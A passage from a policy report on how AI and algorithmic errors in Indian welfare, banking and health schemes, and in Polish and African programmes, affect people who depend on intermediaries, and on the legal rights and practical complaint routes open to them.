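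The ban on face matching keeps a thief from fooling the software with a photograph and taking a widow's pension, but it may also stop the widow from taking it herself. Maniyar acknowledges that farm workers, labourers and elderly people often have worn fingerprints, and recommends iris scanners for them. An agent who earns a small commission on each withdrawal may not want to buy a scanner for a few customers.

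Face matching continues elsewhere in banking. In September 2026 the authority that runs Aadhaar released software that lets banks match faces on their own servers, according to Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026).

Other AI works out of the agent's sight. *RBI Speeds Up IDPIC Rollout To Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (Rao, 2026) describes a platform, which eight banks were testing, that uses AI to share fraud warnings between banks. It covers digital payments generally, not agents specifically. Lenders also use software to score loan applicants, and some payment services accept spoken instructions. Very little public evidence exists about how either works when an agent operates it for a customer.

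Banks used fingerprint matching at counters well before the current generation of AI, and most published figures on failed withdrawals come from that period.

### A refused withdrawal

Suppose a widow asks an agent for 2,000 rupees of her pension. He enters her bank and her Aadhaar number, scans her finger, and gets an error message. The table lists some possible causes, based on how the system works and on reasons given in studies of failed payments. No one has tested how well agents can tell these causes apart.

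| Possible cause | What could reveal it | AI error? |
|---|---|---|
| The software fails to match her finger, eye or face | A different kind of scan succeeds | Yes, if the matching uses AI |
| Weak signal or a server fault | Other customers' payments fail too | No |
| Her account has no link to her Aadhaar number | Her bank's records | No |
| Too little money in the account | A balance enquiry | No |
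| Fraud software blocks a genuine payment | The bank's fraud team | Yes, if the software uses AI |
| The rules no longer allow this kind of scan | A notice from the agent's payment platform | No |
| The agent is lying | A text message from her bank, or a second agent | No |

These all look much the same to the widow, because the agent tells her that the withdrawal has failed. If she can't read the screen, she depends on him for the reason too. A dishonest agent could complete the withdrawal, tell her it had failed, and keep the money. She could find out from her bank's text message, but only if she has a phone and someone to read the message to her. The central bank's directions in *Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (RBI, 2025) have required banks to vet agents more carefully since January 2026. Vetting should reduce the number of dishonest agents, but it does not help her recognise one.

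An honest agent can rule out some causes by checking the customer's balance or trying another finger, but he may still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, face matching may work for the balance enquiry and then return an error for the withdrawal. He might reasonably think that the software had failed to recognise her the second time, when NPCI no longer permits face matching for withdrawals. Maniyar warns agents that the ban is almost certainly the cause of unexplained failures of this kind.

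The agent may have known the widow for twenty years, so he is very well placed to notice when the software fails to recognise her. However, the system doesn't let him vouch for her. This safeguard makes sense, because an agent who could vouch for customers could also empty their accounts, but it means he can't use what he knows to get her paid.

### How often payments fail

Several studies measured failed AePS payments when agents relied mainly on fingerprints. ISB's *Analysis of failures in Aadhaar enabled Payment System* covers about 600,000 customers in 11 states from December 2014 to June 2017. The share of first transactions that failed ranged from 32 per cent in Orissa to 49 per cent in Haryana. The main reasons included accounts not linked to an Aadhaar number and accounts with too little money, neither of which is a biometric matching error.

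*Fintech For The Poor* likewise found that nearly a third of transactions failed. The failure rate fell steeply as customers gained experience, and people kept using the system despite the failures. The study attributes their continued use to convenience, though a customer whose nearest branch was a day's journey away may have had little choice.

FinDev Gateway's *Grappling With India's National Biometric-Based Payments System* (2018) describes a project with an even higher failure rate, 56 per cent. About 45 per cent of the failures were technical, such as a poor internet connection, and 20 per cent were user problems, such as a wrong Aadhaar number. The other 35 per cent were biometric mismatches. Most of the women in the project did heavy manual work that had worn down their fingerprints. Mismatches therefore stopped about 20 per cent of all attempted transactions (0.35 × 56).

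More recent national figures are lower. According to ISB, from August 2021 to July 2022, 17.73 per cent of AePS transactions failed for reasons such as an insufficient balance and 4.95 per cent for technical reasons, a total of 22.7 per cent. ISB does not state which group includes biometric mismatches. The earlier figure of 56 per cent comes from one project with many manual workers, so the difference is not reliable evidence of a downward trend.

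Banks would need to count people as well as transactions to know how many customers they are turning away. Suppose 20 per cent of attempts end in a mismatch and each customer tries three times. If every customer has the same 20 per cent chance of failing each time, 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent will leave unpaid. But if the failures all come from the fifth of customers whose fingerprints are too worn to read, 20 per cent will.

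No published study appears to measure how well bank agents catch AI errors, and none of these figures include a false-refusal rate for face matching. Researchers could study both by recruiting customers whose identity and balance they had already confirmed, then comparing the agent's stated reason for each refusal with the bank's records.

### Face recognition in India's Poshan Tracker

The harm from a false refusal is better documented in India's food scheme for pregnant women, new mothers and young children. The intermediaries are about 1.4 million Anganwadi workers, women who run village childcare centres and hand out the rations. Since 1 July 2025 they have had to scan a woman's face with the Poshan Tracker app before giving her a ration to take home. PIB, the Indian government's press office, presents the scan as a way to prevent theft, remove invented names from the lists and confirm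 that registered people receive their food.

A woman must first verify her Aadhaar details, which may require a one-time password sent to the phone number on her record. The worker then points her phone at the woman's face, and the app compares the live image with an older photograph. *When A Face Scan Decides Who Eats And Who Keeps Their Job* (Rizwan, 2025) describes a woman in Delhi who was eight months pregnant and had come back for the third day in a row. The worker suggested that she cover her head as she had in the old photograph, and after several more attempts the app accepted her.

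*AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes Preeti, a woman in Bihar who fared worse. When Rizwan met her in November 2025, she was nine months pregnant and anaemic, and she had gone without rations for four months because her face did not match a photograph from before her marriage. She twice travelled four kilometres to update it, but both times officials told her that the server was down, and she did not know where to complain. She was still missing from the list when the article appeared in March 2026, roughly eight months after the refusals began.

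Noticing the error in these cases took no medical or legal expertise, because the woman knew who she was and the worker usually knew her too. But the worker could change only the conditions of the scan, for example by moving into better light or asking the woman to wipe her face. One worker, Shalu, visited a new mother at home three times without getting a match. Shalu finally gave her the food and recorded it by hand, hoping that her supervisor would understand. She said workers had once been allowed to verify people manually but no longer were.

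Supervisors often made the problem worse. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted the government's dashboard to show everyone passing the face scan. Some supervisors told them to remove women who repeatedly failed and add others who could pass. Suppose a centre has 50 women on its list and the app fails to recognise four of them. The dashboard shows a pass rate of 92 per cent. If the worker replaces those four with women the app recognises, the rate rises to 100 per cent, and the ministry sees an improvement although four women have lost their food.

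One supervisor also warned that the next month's supplies would depend on how many people had passed the scan. A worker who fed someone without a match could therefore have less food for everybody later. Shyamla Devi, a worker in Jharkhand, had to remove at least four children because of failures linked to their mothers' records. She kept feeding them from whatever the centre received.

Neighbours sometimes blamed the workers, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. Neelam, a worker in Bihar, said people thought she was keeping the rations for herself. Another worker, who earned 10,500 rupees a month, spent almost 1,000 of it taking women to an office 12 kilometres away where the signal was strong enough for verification.

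Not all of these exclusions were AI errors. Scroll, an Indian news site, describes how missing documents, phones and passwords exclude people, as face scans do. Renu, a mother in Jharkhand, no longer looked like her photograph from eight years earlier, but she also could not receive the one-time password because her husband had the phone in Delhi. Better face matching would not have helped someone who never reached the face scan.

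The government's figures have a similar problem. Of 47.3 million eligible people, 45.1 million had completed the paperwork by the end of 2025, and 27.9 million, or 59 per cent of those eligible, had received rations through face recognition (Rizwan gives 52.7 per cent). The remaining 17.2 million or so who had completed the paperwork were not all people the software failed to recognise. Some will have failed the scan, but others may not have come, or may have had nothing to collect, since many centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months.

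Rizwan also estimates that more than a million women could lose their rations if one in ten centres had failures like those at Neelam's, where eight women had lost their places. The multiplication is correct, but there is no evidence that one in ten centres has such failures.

The ministry has not disclosed which software matches the faces or whether anyone tested it on pregnant women. A researcher who examined the app for Rizwan found parts of Google's ML Kit, which detects whether a face is present. Google replied that ML Kit can't recognise individuals. If so, some other software must compare the two images.

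Officials promised changes after meeting a delegation of workers on 3 December 2025. An update on 11 February 2026 allowed pregnant women and new mothers to use other identity documents, such as a voter card, if a supervisor approved. The update came more than seven months after the scans became compulsory, and women who used another document still had to pass a face scan. The change may help women whose Aadhaar photographs are old, but it gives the decision to the supervisors who were under pressure to remove people.

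### Samagra Vedika and the wrong car owner

In the southern Indian state of Telangana, officials did have the power to overrule the software. The state began using the system, Samagra Vedika, in its subsidised food scheme in 2016. It combines records from as many as 30 government databases to assess whether a family is too well off to qualify. Families with a car, for example, do not qualify.

The databases have no common identity number, and clerks may spell the same name in several ways. Amnesty International (2024) explains how the software, from a company called Posidex, tries to link records that belong to the same person, a task known as entity resolution:

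1. It cleans the data, discards obvious mismatches and groups records that may be similar.
2. It compares pairs of records within a group by details such as name, address and date of birth, and estimates how likely they are to belong to the same person.
3. It gathers the matching records into a single profile.

The software has to accept imperfect matches, or it would miss a person whose name appears as "Murali" in one database and "Muralee" in another. But the looser the matches it accepts, the more often it will link two different people. It wrongly linked Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, to Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

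Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that the state cancelled the food card of his wife, Bismillah Bee, in 2016. Officials left her renewal application undecided for years and rejected it in 2021 because of the supposed car. A charity helped her trace the car to its real owner. Officials then accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, claiming that her family's income was too high. The report found this claim to be untrue. She was still waiting in January 2024.

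An official who visited the family's three crowded rooms might have doubted that they owned a car. The rules still required physical checks, but Bee said that nobody came. Officials could accept the software's result or reject it with reasons and evidence, so accepting a wrong match took less work than questioning it. Bee, who peeled garlic for a living, had to investigate the match herself without access to the databases.

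Bee's seven years without a card cannot all be attributed to the software, because the car became the stated reason only in 2021. The statewide figures call for the same caution, since Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards from 2014 to 2019 but did not begin using Samagra Vedika in the food scheme until 2016.

In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India considered a complaint that the state had cancelled 1.9 million cards without hearing the holders. It ordered officials to verify the cancelled cards in the field. 491,899 families applied for a recheck. By July 2022, the state had processed 205,734 of their applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent of those processed.

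The Pulitzer Center compares this with the government's statement that the system linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under five per cent of cases. The government's figure is a share of matches, while the other is a share of rechecked cards, some of which the state may have cancelled for reasons unrelated to the software. People who applied for a recheck may also have been more likely to have a good case, but wrongly excluded families that never applied are not counted.

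A low error rate can still mean that many refusals are wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants own a car. The software correctly identifies 18 of them and wrongly links 1 per cent of the other 980, or about 10 people, to somebody else's car. It therefore flags about 28 people, 10 of whom do not own a car. An official who sees only the flagged cases should expect more than a third of them to be wrong, even if she has been told that the software has "high precision".

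The 15,471 restored cards are strong evidence that thousands of families lost food they were entitled to. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* describes them as more than 15,000 people, but each card serves a household, so the number of people was probably several times higher. It is not known how many of the families lost their cards because of a false match.

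Even experienced investigators struggled to get this information. In *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, Shrivastava (2024) describes two years of work with a colleague and more than 50 requests for public records. They found individual families fairly easily, but had to piece together the total from figures given to the courts and the state assembly. The state would not release the source code because Posidex held rights over it. Amnesty International also tried to audit the software but gave up because it could not get access.

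Correction remained slow even after the courts stepped in. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found that another woman, Maher Bee, was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued them. The software had listed her family as car owners, although her husband had a paralysed leg and could not drive. According to NewsMeter's *Telangana HC upholds Rosmerta Technologies’ disqualification from smart ration cards tender*, the state issued more than 561,000 new cards in July 2025, about 20 months after the ruling. It is unclear whether either woman received one. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state was also using Samagra Vedika to screen new applications, so a family could face the same false match again.

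Other Indian states have had similar problems. In Haryana, according to Shrivastava, software recorded several thousand living people as dead, and the government stopped their old-age and widows' pensions. A clerk can easily recognise this error when the pensioner is standing in front of him, but he still needs the authority to change the record. Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* observes that digital systems often replace the old middlemen with enrolment agents and help-desk operators.

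### Profiling in Polish job centres

In an older example, Polish job centres profiled unemployed people with software that used a fairly simple scoring method rather than modern AI. An adviser interviewed each person, entered the answers and received a profile, which determined what help the job centre could offer. A person might be unable to get a training course because of, say, how far she said she was willing to travel.

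The adviser had just spoken to the person, so she was well placed to notice a profile that did not fit. She could also change it, unlike an Anganwadi worker faced with a failed scan. Yet advisers changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Given their workloads and the pressure from some managers, it is more likely that many advisers left doubtful profiles alone than that the scores were almost always right.

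Unemployed people could not formally appeal against their profiles. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had improperly set out the rules for collecting people's data, and the government abandoned profiling the following year, after about five years of use. The ruling did not correct individual profiles.

### Farm advice through an agent

In Malawi, the charity Opportunity International developed Ulangizi, a chatbot that answers farming questions in Chichewa and English on WhatsApp. Many farmers have no smartphone, so local support agents ask it questions for them. An agent might photograph a spotted maize leaf, play the chatbot's reply aloud, and discuss it with the farmer.

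The farmer knows when she planted, what she has already sprayed and what she can afford, so if she hears the whole reply she can object to advice that doesn't suit her field. She may be much less able to judge whether the chatbot has identified the disease correctly. If it is wrong, she may not find out until the crop fails weeks later, and even then drought or bad seed could seem just as likely to be the cause. No figures appear to have been published on how often Ulangizi's agents catch its mistakes.

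In *Please Mind the Sociotechnical Gap*, Raghunath (2025) studied farmers in north-western Tanzania and built a directory that about 1,000 of them, in 100 villages, could use to find 10,000 agricultural businesses. It had versions for smartphones and basic phones, and even farmers with smartphones often preferred the basic-phone version, although it was harder to use. Raghunath then proposed that mobile-money agents, who exchange cash for money held in phone accounts, help farmers find what they need. She held focus groups with agents and ran a pilot in which they helped people who were uncomfortable with the technology.

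The directory used menus rather than AI, which makes its errors easier to discover. A farmer who gets the wrong number for a seed shop from the agent learns of the mistake when she calls. She has no such early sign if a chatbot recommends the wrong pesticide. Agents who helped with the directory would therefore need further support before they could safely help with a chatbot.

Farmers may also reject good advice. In a separate experiment in urban India, Raghunath found that patients often rejected correct advice from medical chatbots when it conflicted with local treatment habits. Prompts suited to the local context made them more willing to accept it. An agent who farms nearby could provide that context, but he may share the farmer's habits and reject the advice before the farmer hears it.

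An agent who lives in the village can at least look at the maize again two weeks later. If he reported what he found to the people who maintain the chatbot, they could learn about errors that neither he nor the farmer noticed at the time. He would need to be paid for the visit, because a shopkeeper's commission on cash withdrawals doesn't cover crop inspections.

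## Legal rights and complaint routes for the affected person

A farmer who followed a chatbot's bad advice needs another way to report it if the agent who operated the chatbot never comes back to look at the maize. A complaint route lets the affected person have an outcome reviewed without depending on the intermediary. Most laws and official guidance on AI give duties to the organisation that uses a system and powers to its staff, but much less to the person the output concerns.

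### Who can do what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law of this kind. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in welfare, employment and credit. In the Act, the operating organisation in the chain of roles is the "deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. If a caseworker oversees the system, her client gets none of these powers. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this problem unevenly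 between developers and deployers. Awareness may not help much, since general warnings about AI mistakes have a poor record.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The article does not specify the form of this notice, so a client who can't read might get a printed one. The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a claimant who learns of a mistake a year later, when the benefits office asks for repayment.

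The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on people's rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, these services can include health care and social services. The assessment must describe the oversight and complaint arrangements. The deployer sends the results to a regulator, so the client may never learn that a complaint route exists.

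The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the affected person's main right. If a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If a family were refused food because somebody else's car was recorded as theirs, as happened in Telangana, this explanation could help them find out which record was wrong. But Article 86 does not oblige the deployer to correct the record, and the affected person has to know about the decision before she can ask for an explanation.

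Anyone may also complain to a regulator under Article 85 if they think an organisation has broken the Act. The regulator can act against the organisation, but it is not responsible for restoring one family's benefits.

European data-protection law already gives people some rights over automated decisions, including the right to have a person review them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 applies only where this older law does not already entitle someone to an explanation. The older rights cover only fully automated decisions, so an organisation can argue that they do not apply when a clerk makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court limited this argument by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

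### Which uses count as high-risk, and from when

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) are not binding, but national regulators will probably follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. One of their examples of a high-risk system is employment agency software that matches jobseekers with vacancies. It is high-risk even though caseworkers use its output, partly because they may rely on it heavily to get through large numbers of applications.

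McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits on behalf of a public authority as another high-risk use. According to DLA Piper (2026), the guidelines treat bank accounts and payments as essential services, but the high-risk category for banks covers only AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness. The category also exempts fraud detection, according to Modulos, a compliance software company.

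The table shows how these rules would apply to the uses of AI described in earlier sections if those uses took place in the EU. Its entries are interpretations of the law, not legal rulings.

| Use | High-risk? | Rights to notice and explanation under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits office's AI assesses a claim | Yes | Yes |
| A job centre's AI ranks vacancies for a jobseeker | Yes | Yes |
| A bank's AI scores a loan applicant | Yes | Yes |
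| A bank's AI blocks a payment as suspected fraud | Probably not | No |
| A face scan confirms that a bank customer is who she says she is | Probably not | No |
| A charity's chatbot helps a caseworker advise a client | Probably not | No |
| An app looks for signs of disease | Often, as a medical device | Usually no |

AI in medical devices can be high-risk under a separate part of the EU AI Act, but the rights to notice and explanation cover only the uses listed in Annex III, which deals with areas such as benefits, employment and credit. If an app wrongly rates a man's cough as low risk, he would therefore have neither right under the Act unless the app also falls under one of the listed uses. The Act also requires that people who interact directly with a chatbot be told they are dealing with AI, so a caseworker who uses one on a client's behalf would be told, but the client would not.

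Most of these rules do not apply yet. Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, but it did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The right therefore probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

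The Act will not apply to systems already in use unless someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A claimant whose benefits office already uses AI may therefore have to wait until then for an explanation, and a private lender's customers may never get one if the lender doesn't significantly change the design of its software.

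The training duty is in force, but it was weakened in July 2026. Before then, organisations had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. The duty also covers other people who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, which would include a bank's agents.

### Data protection in India and Kenya, and the WHO's advice

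India relies mainly on general data-protection and banking law. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them, have mistakes corrected and complain. Under rules published in November 2025, most of the corresponding duties on organisations were to take effect in May 2027.

The Act has several weaknesses for people who depend on an intermediary. It contains no right to an explanation of an AI's output. The rights to see and correct data apply when an organisation processes data with the person's consent, but the state can use other legal grounds when it provides benefits. A woman whom a state database wrongly lists as a car owner may therefore be unable to use these rights. Organisations must offer consent requests in any of 22 Indian languages, but a woman who cannot read benefits from this only if someone reads the request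 to her.

A person with a complaint must take it first to the organisation and then to a Data Protection Board designed to work online. The Act allows a fine of up to 10,000 rupees for a false or frivolous complaint, which is about a month's pay for one of the Anganwadi workers interviewed about face scans. The risk of a fine could easily deter someone with a genuine complaint.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives stronger formal protection. An organisation that makes a significant decision by automated means alone must notify the person in writing, and the person can ask it to reconsider. As in Europe, these rights may not apply when a clerk acts as an intermediary between the software and the claimant, because the decision may not count as made by "automated means alone". The written notice is also of little use to someone who can't read it.

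The World Health Organization (WHO) has published guidance on AI in health but cannot enforce it. Under its 2021 principles, people should be able to question decisions based on algorithms and obtain redress. Its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include LLMs that handle images and sound, warns that health workers may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught. It recommends independent audits after release when such a model is used on a large scale. It also suggests that governments consider compensation funds that pay injured patients without proof of fault. Such a fund would help a patient whose health worker, clinic and developer blame one another, but she would still have to know that the advice had harmed her.

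### A refused payment and the banking ombudsman

Customers of Indian bank agents have a clearer route for complaints. The central bank's rules make a bank responsible to customers for what its agents do or fail to do, so a widow cheated by a shopkeeper acting as the bank's agent can hold the bank to account.

The widow may not need to complain if the bank takes money from her account but the payment fails at the counter. A 2019 Reserve Bank circular gave banks five days to return the money, then required them to pay 100 rupees for each day of delay without waiting for the customer to ask. This is a good model for people who are unlikely to complain, but it depends on the bank having a record of the missing money. When the software wrongly rejects her fingerprint, no money leaves her account, so nothing triggers compensation.

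She would then have to complain to the bank. If that fails, she can go to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, whose revised scheme took effect on 1 July 2026 (Outlook Money, *RBI Integrated Ombudsman Scheme Takes Effect From July 1*, 2026). She can file online, by email or on paper (Growxcd, *Salient Features of RBI*, a lender's summary of the scheme). The ombudsman is not bound by rules of evidence (Siasat, *RBI issues revised Integrated Ombudsman Scheme 2026*, 2026), so in principle her own account of what happened could be enough.

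According to Canara Bank's *Salient Features of The Reserve Bank Integrated Ombudsman Scheme, 2026*, the ombudsman can award up to 3 million rupees for losses and another 300,000 for distress and expenses. These generous limits matter little to a widow who wants 2,000 rupees of her pension this week. The bus fare, the form and the wait are more likely to make her give up.

She may also struggle to work out whom to complain about, since the agent may work for a different bank from hers. If her fingerprint fails to match her Aadhaar record, either bank could blame the authority that runs Aadhaar, which the Reserve Bank does not regulate. No published decision seems to settle whether the ombudsman would treat a false refusal as poor service by a bank.

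The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025) makes proposals for AI in finance. One principle, quoted by the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025), is that AI should be understandable "to entities deploying them", meaning the banks. It does not mention customers' understanding. According to Mondaq's summary, the report also recommends that banks describe their AI and complaint handling in their annual reports, and that the Reserve Bank develop graded rules on liability. A journalist or consumer group could use the annual reports to find out which banks have a working complaint route, though the reports would not help the widow directly. Banks do not have to follow these recommendations until the Reserve Bank turns them into rules.

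### Six practical routes

Legal rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know an AI was involved or can't reach the people in charge. An operating organisation can deal with both problems fairly cheaply. The table compares six measures it could take.

| Measure | Does she need a phone? | Does she need to read? | Does it bypass the worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken notice that the worker used AI | No | No | No |
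| Worker reads the entered facts back | No | No | No |
| Paper slip with a case number | No | Not if someone reads it to her later | Yes, once she has the slip |
| Free telephone line | Yes, but she can borrow one | Not if a person answers | Yes |
| Calls to a sample of households | Yes, unless someone visits | No | Yes |
| Public hearing on the records | No | No | Mostly |

A spoken notice can be one sentence: "I asked a computer program about this, and it can be wrong." This gives the patient a reason to question advice she might otherwise accept as her neighbour's own knowledge. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, the EU accepts spoken announcements for a related duty to tell people about software that reads emotions or sorts people by their physical features. But the worker has to give the notice, and some ASHAs planned to hide the app's failures from patients. No study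 seems to have tested whether patients object to wrong advice more often after hearing such a notice.

Reading facts back is probably more useful, because the affected person can correct them. In a 2004 study, Barenfanger and colleagues had American laboratory staff ask people to repeat the results they heard by telephone. This revealed errors in 29 of 822 calls, about 3.5 per cent, which staff could correct at once. Those calls were between professionals, who are used to correcting one another, whereas patients who nod through an appointment may also say yes to a wrong fact. An open question, such as "How old are you?", would make this mistake less likely, though neither kind of question can reveal a wrong dose.

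A paper slip could give the date, the worker's name, the advice or decision, a case number and a telephone number. A relative, charity or second clinic could then find the right record, even if the patient can't read. This would have helped Preeti in Bihar, who lost her food rations and did not know where to complain. There is indirect evidence that paper can strengthen a poor household's position. In an experiment in more than 550 Indonesian villages, published in 2018, Banerjee and colleagues sent households cards describing a subsidised rice programme. Eligible households in villages with cards received 26 per cent more subsidy, apparently because they could bargain better with local officials. Those cards came by post, whereas the worker would have to hand over a slip and might choose not to. A slip that mentions contraception can also be dangerous if a hostile relative finds it, so in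 such cases it should carry only a number.

A free telephone line needs staff who speak the caller's language, can look up the case and have the power to change the outcome. Otherwise the operator can only send the caller back to the worker. There appear to be no published figures on how many people have had an AI error corrected through such a line. People also can't use a line to report mistakes they haven't noticed.

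An organisation can avoid some of this problem by making the calls itself. In Telangana, Muralidharan and colleagues tested this on a programme that paid 5.7 million farmers. They told officials in randomly chosen areas that callers would ask a sample of farmers whether they had received their money. The number of farmers who went unpaid fell by 7.8 per cent, and the calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. The officials handed out the payments without AI, so the experiment shows that calls can make workers more diligent, but not that they reveal software errors.

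The choice of whom to call matters, because a bank that phones only customers with completed withdrawals will never hear from those whose withdrawals it refused. A health programme that phones only people with numbers on file will miss the poorest families, so it should visit a few of them. The caller should also ask factual questions, such as "How many tablets did she tell you to take?", because a patient may be satisfied with a wrong dose.

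People can take part in public hearings on official records, known in India as social audits, without owning a phone or being able to read. A trained team obtains the records, visits households to compare them with what people say, and reads the results aloud at a meeting where officials have to respond. For a welfare algorithm, the team could read out the reason for each cancelled food card, and neighbours would soon point out errors, such as a record that a rickshaw puller owns a car. These hearings would not suit medical advice, which patients have good reason to keep private.

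The evidence on social audits is mixed. Afridi and Iversen (2014) studied repeated audits of a rural jobs programme in Andhra Pradesh from 2006 to 2010. The audits uncovered many irregularities, and the amount lost per wage irregularity fell modestly. But irregularities involving materials, which were harder to detect, increased. Officials rarely faced serious consequences. A hearing can establish that a record is wrong, but someone still has to correct it. Telangana was slow to make corrections even after a court ordered it to recheck food cards.

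### PROMPTS and direct access

Mothers in Kenya use the PROMPTS service directly, without an intermediary. The charity Jacaranda Health first used it to send appointment reminders. Mothers replied with questions, and nurses answered them one by one until there were too many. The service is free and works on a basic phone. NPR reports that the AI flags about 7 per cent of messages as possibly urgent and sends them straight to a nurse, who can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her.

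If 7 per cent of 15,000 daily messages are urgent, that is 1,050 urgent messages a day. Jacaranda employs 18 nurses around the clock. If all of them worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else, each would handle about 58 urgent messages, with about eight minutes for each. They also audit the AI's ordinary answers, so they must have less time than that.

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asked NPR what would happen if the system treated an urgent message as routine. ASHABot's forwarding rule had the same weakness. NPR gives no figure for missed emergencies, but at an invented rate of 1 urgent message in 200 among the other 13,950, nurses would miss about 70 a day unless an audit found them. Unlike a patient who hears advice from a health worker, though, the mother can see that the reply does not mention her bleeding, and she can write again.

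Direct access also gives Jacaranda information about clinics that health workers might not volunteer. For instance, many mothers report having their blood pressure checked, but few report a breast examination. Smisha Agarwal of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that letting a mother ask what she wants to know, privately and on her own phone, is "a fundamental change in power".

PROMPTS helps only women who have a phone and can use it. A woman who shares one with her husband may not want to ask about contraception. PROMPTS understands English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi dialect that mixes the two, so a woman who speaks only Turkana or Somali would need a translator. An urgent referral is also of little use if the nearest hospital is a day away. A service like PROMPTS could mean fewer people depend on an intermediary, but those who still do would tend to have the least schooling and money.

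### Last Mile Health's commitments

Last Mile Health, a charity that supports community health workers in Africa, published its principles for AI in April 2026. For now, it promises quality assurance and clinical review to catch the AI's mistakes before they reach a patient. Once there is enough evidence to do so safely, it wants to concentrate human oversight where it matters most. It also says that workers should feel able to override the AI, and that it will pause and revise tools when monitoring reveals problems.

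The charity cites a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries. Eighty per cent already used AI in their daily work, and half had received little or no training in it. One in six did not feel confident about when to question its recommendations. Some of the workers who did feel confident are probably mistaken, given how readily ASHAs in the Rajasthan experiment accepted wrong advice.

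In Ethiopia, Last Mile Health and the health ministry run HEP Assist, a call centre for community health workers with difficult cases. The worker phones a clinical supervisor, who consults an AI tool trained on the ministry's protocols and talks the worker through the decision. By March 2026 more than 650 workers had used it for over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports that 90 per cent were resolved, meaning the worker got the guidance she asked for. It does not report how often the guidance was right or what happened to the patients.

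The principles provide for feedback from health workers and other users of the tools but do not mention a way for patients to complain. Patients may soon have a greater need for one, because the charity plans to give at least 1,800 workers direct access to HEP Assist so that they no longer depend on call agents. Workers would get faster answers but would lose the supervisor who now hears each case before they act on the AI's advice. Clinical reviewers would then have to catch mistakes before they reached any of the estimated 4.5 million people these workers are due to serve by 2028.
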